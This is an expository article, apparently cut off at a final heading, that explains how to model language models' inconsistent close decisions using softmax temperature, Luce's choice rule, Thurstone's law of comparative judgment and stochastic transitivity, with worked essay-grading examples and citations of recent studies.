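# Modelling Language Models' Close Decisions as Noisy Choices

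## Why a model's decision can be treated as a noisy choice

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time, having learned from a vast amount of writing which pieces tend to follow which. People use these models to write, and also to make decisions such as grading essays, sorting complaints by urgency, or picking the better of two summaries. When asked the same question repeatedly with the same instructions, a model usually gives the same answer if the question is easy, but may give different answers if it is close.

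Psychologists and economists have long dealt with this kind of inconsistency in people. They usually describe a person by the probability of choosing each option, and ask how that probability changes as an option gets better or worse. This approach also suits language models, partly because a model explicitly computes probabilities to produce every answer.

Suppose a teacher has a model compare two nearly equal essays, A and B, 100 times, and it prefers A in 58 runs. The *choice probability* of A is the share of repeated runs, under stated conditions, in which the model picks A, which here is about 0.58. A hundred runs only place the underlying figure between 0.48 and 0.67, so a model with no preference could easily have produced this result. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini never changed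 its verdict on 8 of the 29 pairs, but on its least stable pair it departed from its majority verdict in 46 percent of runs.

### From scores to probabilities

A model's vocabulary consists of *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers call these scores *logits*. A function called softmax then turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. If z(A) is the logit of token A, its probability is

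P(A) = exp(z(A)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. T is the *temperature*, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. A high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token.

In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-service system must choose its next action, and each action corresponds to one token. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

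| Temperature | P(look up) | P(escalate) | ln[P(look up)/P(escalate)] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 2.30 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.575 |

The last column follows a simple rule. When we divide one token's probability by another's, the sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the natural logarithm leaves

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (z(A) − z(B))/T.

The two logits in the example differ by 1.15, so the column reads 1.15 divided by 0.5, by 1 and by 2. If A and B are the only answers with any real probability, then P(B) = 1 − P(A), and the left-hand side is the *log-odds* of A, ln(p/(1−p)). If other tokens take a share, the formula still gives the log-odds of A among the runs that end in A or B. (Statisticians use "logit" for the log-odds itself, which causes some confusion. Economists, as Hydari and Iqbal note, know the softmax formula as the multinomial logit,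 a standard model of how people choose.)

Log-odds are a natural unit for the *margin*, the distance between a decision and its tipping point. The log-odds are zero at the tipping point, where p = 0.5. The teacher's 58 percent corresponds to a margin of 0.32, a choice probability of 73 percent to about 1, and 95 percent to about 2.9.

Suppose the model answers with a single token, "A" or "B", and the 58 percent came from runs at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the margin doubles to 0.65 and A should win about 66 percent of the time, compared with about 54 percent at temperature 2. The essays and the model's scoring of them are the same in each case, so a choice probability means little without the temperature.

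A temperature of 1 is not always the normal setting either. According to *DoubtLess* (2026), the recommended temperature for the Qwen3 models is 0.6 when they write out their reasoning. The recommended settings also trim the options: the sampler keeps only the 20 most probable tokens, and then only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.95. This trimming can remove the less likely answer entirely. With two possible answer tokens, A and B, the model chooses A in every run once A's logit leads B's by about 1.8. At temperature 1 with no trimming, it would still choose B in about one run in seven.

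### What varies between runs

The most familiar source of variation is *sampling*. After the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the program generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to select one. If token A has probability 0.58, the program selects A when the number is below 0.58. The answers can therefore differ between runs even if the model's scores are the same. Two runs with the same random seed, software and arithmetic will produce identical text.

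Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, so the program takes the highest-scoring token at each step. This is called greedy decoding. Even with this setting, commercial services do not give perfectly repeatable results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traced the problem to rounding. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. That size depends on how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to the user, even though each batch follows fixed arithmetic.

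These numerical differences are tiny and matter only near a tie. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's top-scoring token when it processed a prompt alone and in a batch. The token changed only where the top two logits were within 0.05 of each other. The teacher's essays have a gap of 0.32, so by that standard the differences shouldn't change the verdict. But a model that writes several hundred words before its verdict makes several hundred token choices, and a near-tie at any of them can change the rest of the text.

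Changing the wording of a question or the order of its options gives the model a different input, so it computes different logits. This is true even if the change doesn't matter to a person, who may regard "Which essay is better?" and "Which essay would you rank higher?" as the same question and may not care which essay comes first. In systems that search the web or consult stored memory, the input can also change between runs even when the user types exactly the same words.

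A reported choice probability averages over whatever the experimenter did not hold fixed. This always includes sampling randomness unless the temperature is zero, and on a shared server it also includes numerical differences between runs. It includes the effects of wording and order only if the experimenter varies them. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) repeated each gamble 10 times at temperature 1 with the same wording and order, and measured the effects of order and framing separately. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gave each model every pair of items under four wordings and in both orders, and sampled each combination repeatedly. Pooling all eight combinations gives the model's average choice rate across those wordings and orders, rather than its rate for one particular prompt.

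Pooling runs can also mislead by hiding a *response bias*, a pull towards a position, label or word regardless of what the options contain. Suppose the teacher had shown essay A first in 50 runs and second in the other 50. A might have won 29 times in each order, or 48 times when shown first and 10 times when shown second. Both results total 58 wins, but the second mostly reflects a bias towards the first position.

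### When the model reasons before it answers

The choice probability is easiest to measure when a model replies immediately with "A" or "B", because a single pass through the model gives the probability for that exact prompt. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and for them the probability of the final token differs from the choice probability over whole runs.

Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give the formal version of the distinction. Before any reasoning exists, the probability of answer a is

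P(a) = Σ P(c) × P(a | c),

where c stands for a piece of reasoning that the model might write and the sum covers all of them. Once the model has written one particular piece of reasoning, only P(a | c) for that piece remains. Suppose 58 percent of the teacher's runs contain reasoning that comes down in favour of A, after which the final token is "A" with probability 0.99. In the other 42 percent the reasoning favours B and the probability of "A" is 0.01. The choice probability of A over whole runs is 0.58 × 0.99 + 0.42 × 0.01, or about 0.58. Yet anyone who looked only at the final token would see log-odds of 4.6 in one direction or the other, and would conclude that the decision was never close.

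Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o say which of two texts it preferred, with and without writing an explanation first. They measured the spread of the probabilities at the judgment token as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of comparisons, the standard deviation was 0.065 without the explanation and 0.002 with it. They generated each explanation by greedy decoding, so they saw only one line of reasoning per prompt and could not measure disagreement between possible lines of reasoning.

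Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example, the model measures an object at 3 inches when the right answer is 2, and its confidence in the wrong answer rises steadily as its reasoning approaches that answer. Agreement among 10 separately sampled answers remained useful for detecting errors where the final-token probabilities became less reliable.

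For a reasoning model, the reliable way to estimate a choice probability is to run the whole process many times and count the verdicts. Halving the temperature no longer necessarily doubles the log-odds of the verdict, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning.

*Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines closeness over entire outputs. It places a model's decision boundary at the prompts for which the two most likely complete texts are equally likely, and estimates the gap in likelihood between them from a limited number of samples. This matches how models generate text, but it is awkward for verdicts. The two most likely texts may both contain a verdict for essay A and differ only in phrasing, so a near-tie between them doesn't show whether the verdict will *flip* (change between runs that should agree). We can avoid this problem by sorting sampled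 texts by the verdict they contain and then counting them.

### What an even split can mean

Suppose the teacher runs the comparison another thousand times and the split settles at 50–50 in both orders. One possible explanation is that the model rates the essays equally, which is the natural explanation if they are near-copies.

The model may instead not know which answer is correct. *Multiple latent orderings* asked its models which of two jokes is funnier and which of two American cities has the larger population. An even split between two jokes might mean that they are equally funny, but an even split between two cities of different sizes means that the model lacks the fact or fails to retrieve it. On mathematics problems, *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that answers that rarely appeared in repeated samples were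 nearly always wrong and those that appeared almost every time were nearly always right. Answers that appeared with middling frequency could be right or wrong.

The options may also be hard to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. They don't seem exactly equal either, because then a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) argues that the two options are "on a par", a fourth relation distinct from better, worse and equally good.

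An experiment based on Raz's example would correct a few spelling mistakes in essay A and repeat the comparison. If the model treated the essays as equally good, it should now choose A more often. If A has the better argument and B the better prose, and there is no settled way to weigh one against the other, the corrections may barely change how often it chooses A. The test is imperfect, because a model that responds only weakly to quality would also barely change its choices. Ignorance is easier to detect, because a model that splits evenly over which of two cities has more people should stop doing so once the prompt contains the census figures.

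The inference also fails in the other direction, since options of equal standing need not produce an even split. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat to flip a coin, and both models answered "heads" in every sample. Presumably neither model prefers heads to tails, and "heads" is just the word they are more likely to write.

The format of the question can also hide a tie. In a *forced choice*, the model must name one of the options, however slight its reason. When Yagubyan's two judges scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average gaps between paired answers were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. Yet in direct comparisons the judges regularly named winners, even though they could have declared a tie. Letting a model decline to choose may therefore not help much. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models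 descriptions of preferences that left some bundles of goods incomparable, so the correct reply was "can't decide". The models almost never gave that reply, though they got every matching comparison right when the preferences determined the answer.

Nearly all of this is lost when only a single verdict is recorded. If the teacher runs the comparison once, the verdict would be "A" 58 percent of the time for the close pair and 99 percent of the time for a pair with a clear winner, so an "A" is only 1.7 times as likely when there is a clear winner. Repeating the run at temperature zero does not help, because a model that answers at once would give 100 identical verdicts whether the logit gap was 0.32 or 8.

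## The Luce and Thurstone models of noisy choice

A theory of how choice probabilities are related lets us predict the probabilities for some pairs of options from those for other pairs. Suppose the teacher's language model prefers essay A to essay B in 58 percent of runs, and B to a third essay, C, in 70 percent. A rule that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959 predicts that the model will prefer A to C in 76.3 percent of runs. A law that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 predicts 76.6 percent.

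Luce's and Thurstone's theories are two versions of one kind of model, although they look unrelated. Luce put a constraint on choice probabilities, which can be estimated by counting choices, while Thurstone described a fluctuating process inside the chooser that can't be observed directly. The theories differ mainly in how often they predict a chooser will pick the worse option when the other is clearly better.

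### Luce's axiom and the ratio rule

Luce's choice axiom links choices from a large set of options to choices from a smaller set inside it. Let T be the large set, S the smaller one and x an option in S. The axiom requires that

P(x from T) = P(x from S) × P(anything in S from T).

So choosing x from T is like first choosing the group S and then choosing x from it, as if the other options did not exist. Suppose the language model picks the best of three essays and chooses A in 50 percent of runs, B in 30 percent and C in 20 percent. It chooses A or B in 80 percent of runs, so if the teacher removes C, it should choose A with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. The odds of A against B are 5 to 3 with or without C.

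The ratio rule follows in one step. Give each option a number v(x) equal to its probability of winning against the full collection, and rearrange the axiom:

P(x from S) = v(x) / Σ v(y),

where the sum runs over every option y in S. Multiplying all the v's by the same constant leaves every probability unchanged, so they need not add up to one. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, and the distribution that connects them, notes that the choice probabilities fix the v's in every other respect.

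Since the v's are positive, we can write v(x) = exp(u(x)). The ratio rule then becomes exp(u(x))/Σ exp(u(y)), which is the softmax formula. For two options it simplifies to

P(A over B) = v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model and use it, for example, to rank sports teams from match results. The log-odds of A over B are u(A) − u(B), so under Luce's rule the margin of a decision is the difference between two values. Margins therefore add along a chain. The margin of A over B is 0.32 and that of B over C is 0.85, so the margin of A over C should be 1.17, which gives a 76.3 percent chance of choosing A. The teacher can test the rule by comparing A with C directly.

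Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Negotiation Traits with Collaborative Choice Data*, apply the rule to teams of four who must agree on one of five options that reward them differently. They calculate each option's utility by adding up the members' rewards, with more weight for stronger negotiators, and multiplying the total by a sensitivity parameter. In their worked example, the sensitivity is 2 and the resulting utilities are 3.0, 4.2, 5.0, 3.8 and 4.0, so the team chooses the options with probabilities 0.060, 0.199, 0.444, 0.134 and 0.163. Halving the sensitivity would lower the favourite's probability from 0.444 to 0.313, much as raising the temperature does for a language model. With only the top two options available, the team would choose the favourite 69 percent of the time, because the rule keeps the ratio of their probabilities at 0.444 to 0.199.

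Softmax alone does not guarantee that a language model satisfies the axiom. Luce's rule requires v(A) to stay the same when C is added to the list, but adding C to a prompt changes the input and may change every logit.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two things does not always give the same answer. In one of his examples, an observer compares specimens of handwriting. Each time the observer looks at a specimen, it makes a momentary impression of excellence, which Thurstone called a "discriminal process" to avoid saying whether it was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. This impression varies from one occasion to the next, and its standard deviation, called the specimen's *discriminal dispersion*, is large for an ambiguous specimen. The observer prefers whichever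 specimen makes the better impression at that moment.

Suppose the impression of x follows a normal distribution with mean μx and standard deviation σx, the impression of y follows one with mean μy and standard deviation σy, and the two vary independently. The difference between them is then also normal. Its mean is μx − μy, and its variance is σx² + σy² because the variances of independent quantities add. The observer picks x whenever the difference is above zero, so

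P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Thurstone's full law allows the two impressions to be correlated. If their correlation is r, the variance of their difference is σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy. An observer in a generous mood may see more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive. But seeing one unusually fine specimen may make the other look worse, which makes r negative. Thurstone thought this contrast effect was strong for weights and shades of grey but slight for complex things such as handwriting, where it seemed safe to set r to zero.

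The simplest version, Case V, also assumes that every specimen has the same dispersion σ. The formula is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/(σ√2)).

Thurstone considered this good enough for "rather coarse scaling", such as the scales teachers then used for handwriting and English composition. The 58 percent for essay A corresponds to z = 0.20, so A's mean is 0.29 dispersions (0.20 × 1.41) above B's. In Case V the z values add along a chain, so z for A over C is 0.20 + 0.52, or about 0.73, which corresponds to 76.6 percent.

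Thurstone treated the normal distribution as part of the definition of the scale. Excellence has no independent measure, so we can space the specimens to make the impressions of one of them normally distributed. An experiment can still test this choice, because the same spacing must also make the impressions of the other specimens normal. Thurstone suggested that others test whether triangular distributions fit better.

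### Why Gumbel noise gives Luce's rule

Thurstone's law is a *random utility model*: each option's value varies from one occasion to the next, and the option with the higher value wins. We can write the momentary value as u(x) + ε(x), where u(x) is fixed and ε(x) is noise. Luce's rule contains no noise on its face. But Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley showed in the 1960s that it is also a random utility model, in which the noise follows a *Gumbel distribution*:

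P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−exp(−t)).

This is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. It describes, for instance, the largest of a great many independent draws from any of various common distributions. Yellott calls it the double exponential distribution and gives a short proof of its link to Luce's model.

The proof turns the choice into a race. If Y is a random waiting time with an exponential distribution and an average of 1, then −ln Y has a Gumbel distribution. Since u(x) = ln v(x), the momentary value of x is ln v(x) − ln Y(x), or ln(v(x)/Y(x)). The option with the highest value is therefore the one with the smallest Y(x)/v(x). That quantity is itself a waiting time, for an alarm clock that rings at an average rate of v(x). The chooser takes whichever option's clock rings first. To find the probability that it is x's clock, we multiply the density for x ringing at time t by the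 probability that all the others are still silent, and add up over all times:

P(x) = ∫ v(x) exp(−t Σ v(y)) dt = v(x)/Σ v(y),

with the integral running from zero to infinity.

A program could therefore sample a language model's next token by dividing each logit by the temperature, adding an independent Gumbel draw to each result and choosing the token with the highest total. Each token would be chosen with exactly its softmax probability.

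In a choice between two options, only the difference between their noise terms matters. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which gives Luce's rule for pairs, and Yellott shows that other noise can produce the same curve. The known alternative has a formula that fills a page. Once the choices include sets of three, Gumbel noise is the only independent and identically distributed noise that gives Luce's rule. Pairs are enough to identify normal noise, since no other noise of this kind gives all the pairwise predictions of Case V.

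Yellott also offers a reason why Gumbel noise might be natural. Suppose a guest chooses one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and later chooses one drink from ten identical servings of each. It seems reasonable that the probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Of all the noise distributions Yellott considers, only the Gumbel guarantees this. The best of ten Gumbel draws has the same distribution as a single draw, shifted up by a fixed amount, so all three drinks gain equally. With normal noise, the best of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so a guest who prefers coffee would choose it more often when there are ten servings of each.

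### Only the ratio of value to noise shows in choices

Thurstone's formula depends on the value difference divided by the noise, so doubling all the means and all the dispersions leaves every choice probability the same. A language model that chooses A in 58 percent of runs may therefore have a slight preference with little noise, or a strong preference with a lot of noise. The same is true of Luce's rule, where multiplying the Gumbel noise by a factor s changes the log-odds to (u(A) − u(B))/s.

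A margin in log-odds is therefore a value difference measured in units of noise. Suppose one language model chooses A over B in 73 percent of runs and another does so in 58 percent. The first may assign A and B a larger difference in value, or its choices may just be less noisy. Lowering the temperature, for example, reduces the noise and so increases the margin without changing the logits.

Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens whose dispersions differ. B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's, and C's is 1.5 times B's. B lies above A by one of A's dispersions, and C lies above B by one of B's. Observers should prefer B to A 71 percent of the time and C to B equally often, even though the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B.

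Data on several specimens can reveal such differences in dispersion. If we set the correlations to zero and use one specimen to fix the zero point and the unit, n specimens leave 2n − 2 unknowns. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so four specimens give six proportions for six unknowns. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, Thurstone proposed a criterion for deciding whether a set of data requires unequal dispersions or whether Case V is adequate. Neither the model with unequal dispersions nor Case V recovers the overall unit.

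The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every value changes no comparison. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, set it by requiring the values to sum to zero. Noise that moves every option equally has no effect on comparisons either. If a change of wording raised the value a language model places on every essay by the same amount, comparisons between the essays would stay the same. To detect the change, an experimenter would have to ask for scores as well.

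### How far the predictions differ

Makur and Singh write the family of pairwise models as P(i over j) = F(w(i) − w(j)), where F is the curve that the noise produces. Case V uses the normal curve and Luce's rule uses the logistic one. In the table below, z is the value difference divided by the standard deviation of the noise in that difference. The two curves are scaled differently, but the logistic curve at 1.7z stays within one percentage point of the normal curve at z for every value of z.

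| z | Margin under Luce's rule (1.7z) | Less likely choice, Thurstone | Less likely choice, Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 15.9% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.13% | 0.61% |
| 4 | 6.8 | 0.003% | 0.11% |

For close decisions it hardly matters which model we use. The teacher in the essay example would need about 80,000 runs of A against C to distinguish 76.3 from 76.6 percent. According to Yellott, a table in Luce's 1959 book shows that the two models give virtually identical predictions for pairs.

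In the tails, the gap between the two models is small in percentage points but large as a ratio. At three standard units, Luce's rule predicts about 6,060 upsets per million decisions, four and a half times the 1,350 or so that Thurstone's law predicts. A hundred test runs could not settle which figure is right, since the chance of seeing no upsets is 87 percent under Thurstone and 54 percent under Luce. If we measure a language model on close cases and extrapolate to how often it will get an easy case wrong, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. A few stray responses unrelated to the content, whose frequency is called the lapse rate, could also outnumber the upsets that either model predicts.

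Quite different mechanisms can also produce close agreement on pairs. In 1969 the zoologist Richard Dawkins proposed a model in which each option has a threshold, lower for better options, and the animal's level of excitation varies from moment to moment. If the excitation passes only one option's threshold, the animal chooses that option. If it passes both, the animal picks at random, and if it passes neither, the process starts again. For essay A against C, this model gives 74.8 percent. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's extensive data on pairs very well. Their predictions differ with three options, because under Dawkins's model the chance that the worst option wins does not depend on how good the middle one is. Yellott considers that property too strong to be generally true.

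### The red bus and the blue bus

Under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options does not depend on which other options are available. Economists call this *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* describes it as too strong in many cases and gives the most famous counterexample, in which a traveller chooses between a car, a red bus and a blue bus, and the buses differ only in colour.

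Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* gives the example of a choice between a car and a bus that take equally long, each with a probability of one half. If we count red and blue buses as separate options, Luce's rule gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the car loses a third of its users only because the buses differ in colour. A traveller who doesn't care about colour should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book, using recordings of classical music instead of buses.

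The same thing can happen to the teacher if a student submits essay B twice, with one comma changed, and the language model must pick the best of the three essays. Under Luce's rule, essay A's probability of winning falls from 58 percent to 41 percent, and one of the two versions of B wins 59 percent of the time.

Yellott's example of the guest and the ten cups of coffee is consistent with this, because the host offered the same number of copies of every drink. Luce's rule handles that case well, but it has trouble when only one option is duplicated.

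Thurstone's law has the same problem if the noise is independent. When three options have equal values and equal, independent noise, each must win a third of the time by symmetry, whatever the shape of the noise. But the two buses should not have independent noise. If a traveller feels unusually well disposed towards buses one morning, that applies to both colours. Thurstone's law can represent this with a correlation r between the two buses, while the car's noise remains independent. With normal noise and equal values, the car's probability is

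P(car) = 1/4 + arcsin((1 + r)/2)/(2π).

| Correlation between the buses | P(car) | P(each bus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| 0.9 | 0.449 | 0.275 |
| 0.99 | 0.484 | 0.258 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

Correlated noise also changes how often one option beats a similar one. The variance of the difference between two equally noisy options is 2σ²(1 − r), which shrinks as the correlation r rises, so even a slight advantage can settle most comparisons. Suppose essays A and B are tied, and correcting A's spelling improves it by 0.2 dispersions. If the noise in the two versions of A were independent, the corrected version would beat the original 56 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.99, it wins 92 percent of the time, because almost everything that affects a judgment of one version affects the other equally. Against B, whose noise is independent of A's, the corrected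 essay still wins only 56 percent of the time.

This complicates the spelling test for options that are hard to compare. A language model might almost always recognise that the corrected essay is better than the original, yet barely change its verdict when comparing it with B. This resembles the case of the lawyer and the clarinettist, even though every essay here has a place on a single scale of quality.

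Thurstone pointed out that if every pair of specimens has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed proportions. With a single correlation for the whole series, the unknowns can be solved for once there are five specimens, which give ten proportions for nine unknowns. But a correlation that is the same for every pair cannot represent the two buses as more like each other than like the car. Yellott shows that if the dispersions are equal too, the correlation cannot be determined from choices at all. A useful model of the buses therefore needs outside information about which options resemble each other.

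### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

If a person prefers A to B and B to C, we expect them to prefer A to C. For noisy choices this principle has several versions, some stronger than others, which all assume that P(A over B) and P(B over C) are at least one half.

- *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires P(A over C) to be at least one half.
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
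- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires it to be at least as large as the larger of the two.

The strong version implies the moderate one, which implies the weak one. If A is chosen over B 58 percent of the time and B over C 70 percent of the time, the weak version requires that A be chosen over C at least 50 percent of the time, the moderate version at least 58 percent, and the strong version at least 70 percent.

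Luce's rule and Case V both imply the strong version. In each, the choice probability depends only on the distance between two points on a scale, and the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) calls this property *simple scalability*.

Thurstone's law with unequal dispersions can break the strong version. For example, an ambiguous essay A might lie at 1 with a dispersion of 1, while two clear-cut essays, B and C, lie at 0.5 and 0 with dispersions of 0.1. B then beats C in more than 99.9 percent of comparisons. A is further from C but beats it in only 84 percent, because A's larger dispersion makes the comparison noisier. Correlated noise has a similar effect, as the corrected essay showed.

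With normal noise, the moderate version still holds under both changes. The standard deviation of the difference between A and C is at most the sum of the standard deviations of the differences between A and B and between B and C. The ratio of value difference to noise for A and C is therefore at least the smaller of the other two ratios, and the same is true of the choice probabilities.

Random utility models in general do not guarantee even the weak version. Si gives an example with three equal groups of people, who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Drawing one person at random for each choice gives a random utility model whose most likely choices form a cycle.

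| Model | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone, equal and independent noise (Case V) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thurstone, unequal or correlated noise | Not always | Yes | Yes |
| Random utility models in general | Not always | Not always | Not always |

Pooling people with different tastes can produce milder violations too. In a snack experiment that Si discusses, KitKat beat M&M's in 84 percent of choices, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks in 58 percent, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks in only 61 percent, where Luce's rule would predict 88 percent. The same figures can arise without any noise if 39 percent of people always put fruit first, 58 percent always put it last and the other 3 percent put it between KitKat and M&M's. The low figure for the last pair therefore needn't mean that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. In the snack data and in an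 experiment where people judged the similarity of images, Si found that differences between people accounted for the violations better than differences in how hard the options were to compare.

Pooling a language model's runs across several wordings can produce a mixture of this kind, because the model may rank the options consistently under each wording but differently from one wording to the next. The experimenter can avoid this by calculating the choice probabilities separately for each wording before testing for transitivity.

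Pooling alone can't explain some patterns of choice. Suppose A beats B 90 percent of the time, B beats C 90 percent of the time and A beats C only 60 percent of the time. In a random utility model, A beats B and B beats C together on at least 80 percent of occasions, and A must beat C on all of those, so 60 percent is too low. According to Si, this pattern can come from a single chooser who finds A and C especially hard to compare, but not from any mixture of people who satisfy simple scalability.

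### Why fits break down when the answer never varies

Suppose the language model prefers A to D in all 100 runs. The observed odds are 100 to 0, and their logarithm is infinite. Fitting Luce's rule by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed results most probable, doesn't solve this because no finite margin fits best. The probability of 100 wins in a row is 51 percent if the margin is 5 and 99.5 percent if it is 10, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent as the margin grows. The software therefore either reports an error or stops at a large, arbitrary number.

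Such data give a lower bound on the margin but no upper bound. If the true chance of an upset were above 3 percent, there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 100 runs. We can therefore be fairly confident that the margin is above 3.5, but we can't tell whether it is 4 or 40.

The same problem arises when every option in one group always beats every option in another. Suppose the language model compares ten essays, and each of the best five beats each of the worst five every time. The comparisons within each group may be noisy and well suited to the choice model, but the distance between the groups has no finite estimate.

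Theorists usually exclude these cases by assumption. Yellott stipulates that no choice probability is ever zero or one. Makur and Singh assume that all probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from both, and that a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other. Under these conditions, and with a limit on the size of the values, they prove that a model such as Luce's or Thurstone's has exactly one best fit. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, instead extend the theory to cover choice probabilities of zero. A true probability of one is also possible in a random utility model if the noise has a limited range, since the higher-valued option is then always chosen when the gap in value is large enough.

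People often add a small number of imaginary results, but the margin then depends on how many they add. Adding half a win to each side turns 100–0 into 100.5–0.5 and gives a margin of 5.3, while adding a whole win to each gives 4.6.

Even results just short of unanimity are poor for measurement. Thurstone warned that proportions of 0.99 and 0.55 are not equally reliable guides to the distance between two specimens. With 100 judgments each, the standard error of z is about 0.37 for a proportion of 0.99 and 0.13 for a proportion of 0.55, so Thurstone's formula gives the 0.55 comparison about nine times the weight. Changing a couple of verdicts can move the estimate much further near 100 percent than near a tie.

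The teacher can therefore measure a large distance better through intermediate options. If A never loses to D, the teacher can look for an essay between them that sometimes beats A and sometimes loses to D. Suppose A beats this essay in 90 percent of runs, and this essay beats D in 90 percent. The odds of A over D are then 81 to 1 under Luce's rule and about 192 to 1 under Case V. The teacher would need roughly a thousand direct runs of A against D to tell which prediction is more accurate.

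## Whether language models' choices fit these models

Luce's rule and Thurstone's law with independent noise both assume that a chooser's noisy choices depend on a single scale of value. Researchers usually test this by fitting a scale to some of the choices and checking how well it predicts the rest.

### A Thurstone model fitted to 500 outcomes

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports a large test of this kind on 23 language models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1, showed every pair in both orders, and averaged the results.

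Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, which is too many to ask about. Mazeika and colleagues therefore began by asking about each outcome paired with a fixed number of randomly chosen others, and fitted a first scale to the answers. They then asked about a batch of pairs whose outcomes were close together on that scale and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the scale, and repeated these steps. Near-ties are the most informative comparisons for placing outcomes on a scale, and this method gave more accurate predictions than the same number of randomly chosen questions.

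The scale came from Thurstone's law with independent noise and a separate mean and dispersion for each outcome. This version always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so the preferences it predicts never form a cycle.

To check the fit, Mazeika and colleagues counted how often the scale correctly predicted the language model's choice on pairs left out of the fitting. This accuracy rose steadily with the models' general ability. They also sampled random triples of outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell below 1 percent in the largest models, which date from 2024.

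The accuracy score ignores the size of the margin. If the scale gives an outcome a 55 percent chance and the model picks it in 95 percent of runs, the prediction counts as correct. A high score therefore shows that the scale puts outcomes in roughly the right order, but not that it predicts how often a close decision will flip. Near-ties lower the score of even a perfect scale. If a model's true probability of choosing an outcome is 0.58, a set of 20 answers has a 17 percent chance of favouring the other outcome and a 14 percent chance of splitting evenly.

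### What a good fit shows about values

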